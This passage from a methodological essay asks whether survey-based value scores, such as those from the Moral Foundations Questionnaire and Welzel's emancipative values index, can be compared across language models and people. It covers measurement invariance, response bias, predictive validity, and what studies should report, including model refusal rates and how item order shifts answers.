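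A second reason is that an index doesn't need a common factor. Factor analysis uses a reflective model, in which an unobserved value causes the answers. In a formative model, the answers define the index. In Bratt's example, a researcher can measure alcohol consumption by adding up someone's units of beer, wine and spirits, whether or not people who drink more beer also drink more wine. A poor fit in factor analysis doesn't count against such an index, and the relevant test is whether it predicts what it should according to the theory. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, report that the items of their index of emancipative values can be unrelated among individuals, while country averages are still strongly linked to other country characteristics.

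The third reason is that country comparisons use averages over large samples, in which random errors cancel. In *The mismeasure of culture* (2025), Kusano and colleagues add that invariance testing grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals, which is a different purpose from comparing countries.

Bratt's results support this case in practice. He used data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries to compare simple country averages of trust with scores from a factor model that adjusts for unequal loadings and intercepts. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.98 or higher in every survey round.

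In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that correlating an index with outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. They also point out that factor models for ordered categories can handle answers near the end of the scale, and that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree that mechanical invariance testing can mislead, but use simulations and survey data to show that biased scores can still produce the expected correlations.

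Shared bias can create a correlation between subscales. Suppose two attitudes are unrelated across countries, but people in some countries agree with everything more readily. If the country averages contain as much variance from this tendency as from each attitude, the two scores will correlate at 0.50. Sokolov simulates this problem in the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values*. The main analysis found that the index lacks invariance between cultural zones and between countries, and that only its component on "pro-choice" values was comparable.

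Bratt also found exceptions to the close agreement between averages and factor scores. When he compared survey rounds within a country, the two correlated at only 0.90 for political trust in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. He concludes that simple averages are good enough for describing groups, as long as researchers check them against a factor model, but advises against using them for individuals.

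### Whether this defence works for language models

Most models answer the Care and Fairness items near the top of the scale, which limits how much their answers can vary. A low loading in model data may therefore reflect the scale's upper limit rather than a different understanding of the item. Factor models for ordered categories help only if the answers vary at all.

The argument from averaging applies poorly to language models. A country's average comes from thousands of people whose errors are partly independent. A hundred runs of one model share the same bias, so averaging them removes only the random variation between runs. *GYROval*, which takes its value items from Welzel's own index, notes that this index fails scalar invariance even among people, but the failures in people and in models may differ in size.

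The decisive question is whether the scores predict anything, and the results so far are poor. Jung and colleagues found that test scores predicted everyday behaviour poorly, and Contreras found the same for reactions to concrete situations. Predicting one questionnaire's scores well from another's would not be enough, because response bias alone can make unrelated forward-keyed subscales correlate. Researchers should therefore test predictions against behaviour that they score without a rating scale.

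The defence looks more promising for comparisons within one model, because researchers can change a model and see what follows, which they can rarely do with countries. Han and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations toward a value raised its questionnaire score for that value and also changed its answers to separate dilemmas. So a rise in a subscale score could be a useful sign of a change within one model, even if the score's level cannot be meaningfully compared with people's scores.

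### What a study should report

A reader can judge for herself which comparisons a score supports if the study reports a few things alongside it.

| What to report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Whether the respondents are models, personas or runs, and how many are independent | Where the variance comes from |
| The answers to every item, including refusals | Whether a few items drive the score; others can fit their own factor model |
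| The variance of each item, and how many items never vary | Whether alpha and correlations mean anything |
| Results with the response scale reversed and the items reworded | How much the presentation moves the score |
| CFI and RMSEA next to alpha, and correlations between subscales, for people and models | Whether the items form the intended factor |

A confidence interval from repeated runs measures how precisely a study knows one model's average answer under one prompt. Researchers can make it as narrow as they like by adding runs, but it doesn't account for any intercept gap.

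How often models refuse or repeat the same answer also varies enough between models to change a subscale. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each survey question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the time and Mistral's large model less than 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave identical answers on 77% of the questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek V4. To compare the models fairly, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. A study of the MFQ-30 that drops items should list them, because a Purity score from four items is not the same index as one from six.

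Readers also need to know the language of the items and whether the model saw them one at a time or all together. Contreras cites research in which translating an item changed scores by 5% to 20%, and another study in which models moved up to 1.2 standard deviations toward the socially desirable answer as they saw more items.

A study with too few models for a factor analysis can still publish the item answers and report results for individual items. For example, it could report that a model agreed more than the human average with five of the six Authority items under both numberings of the scale.
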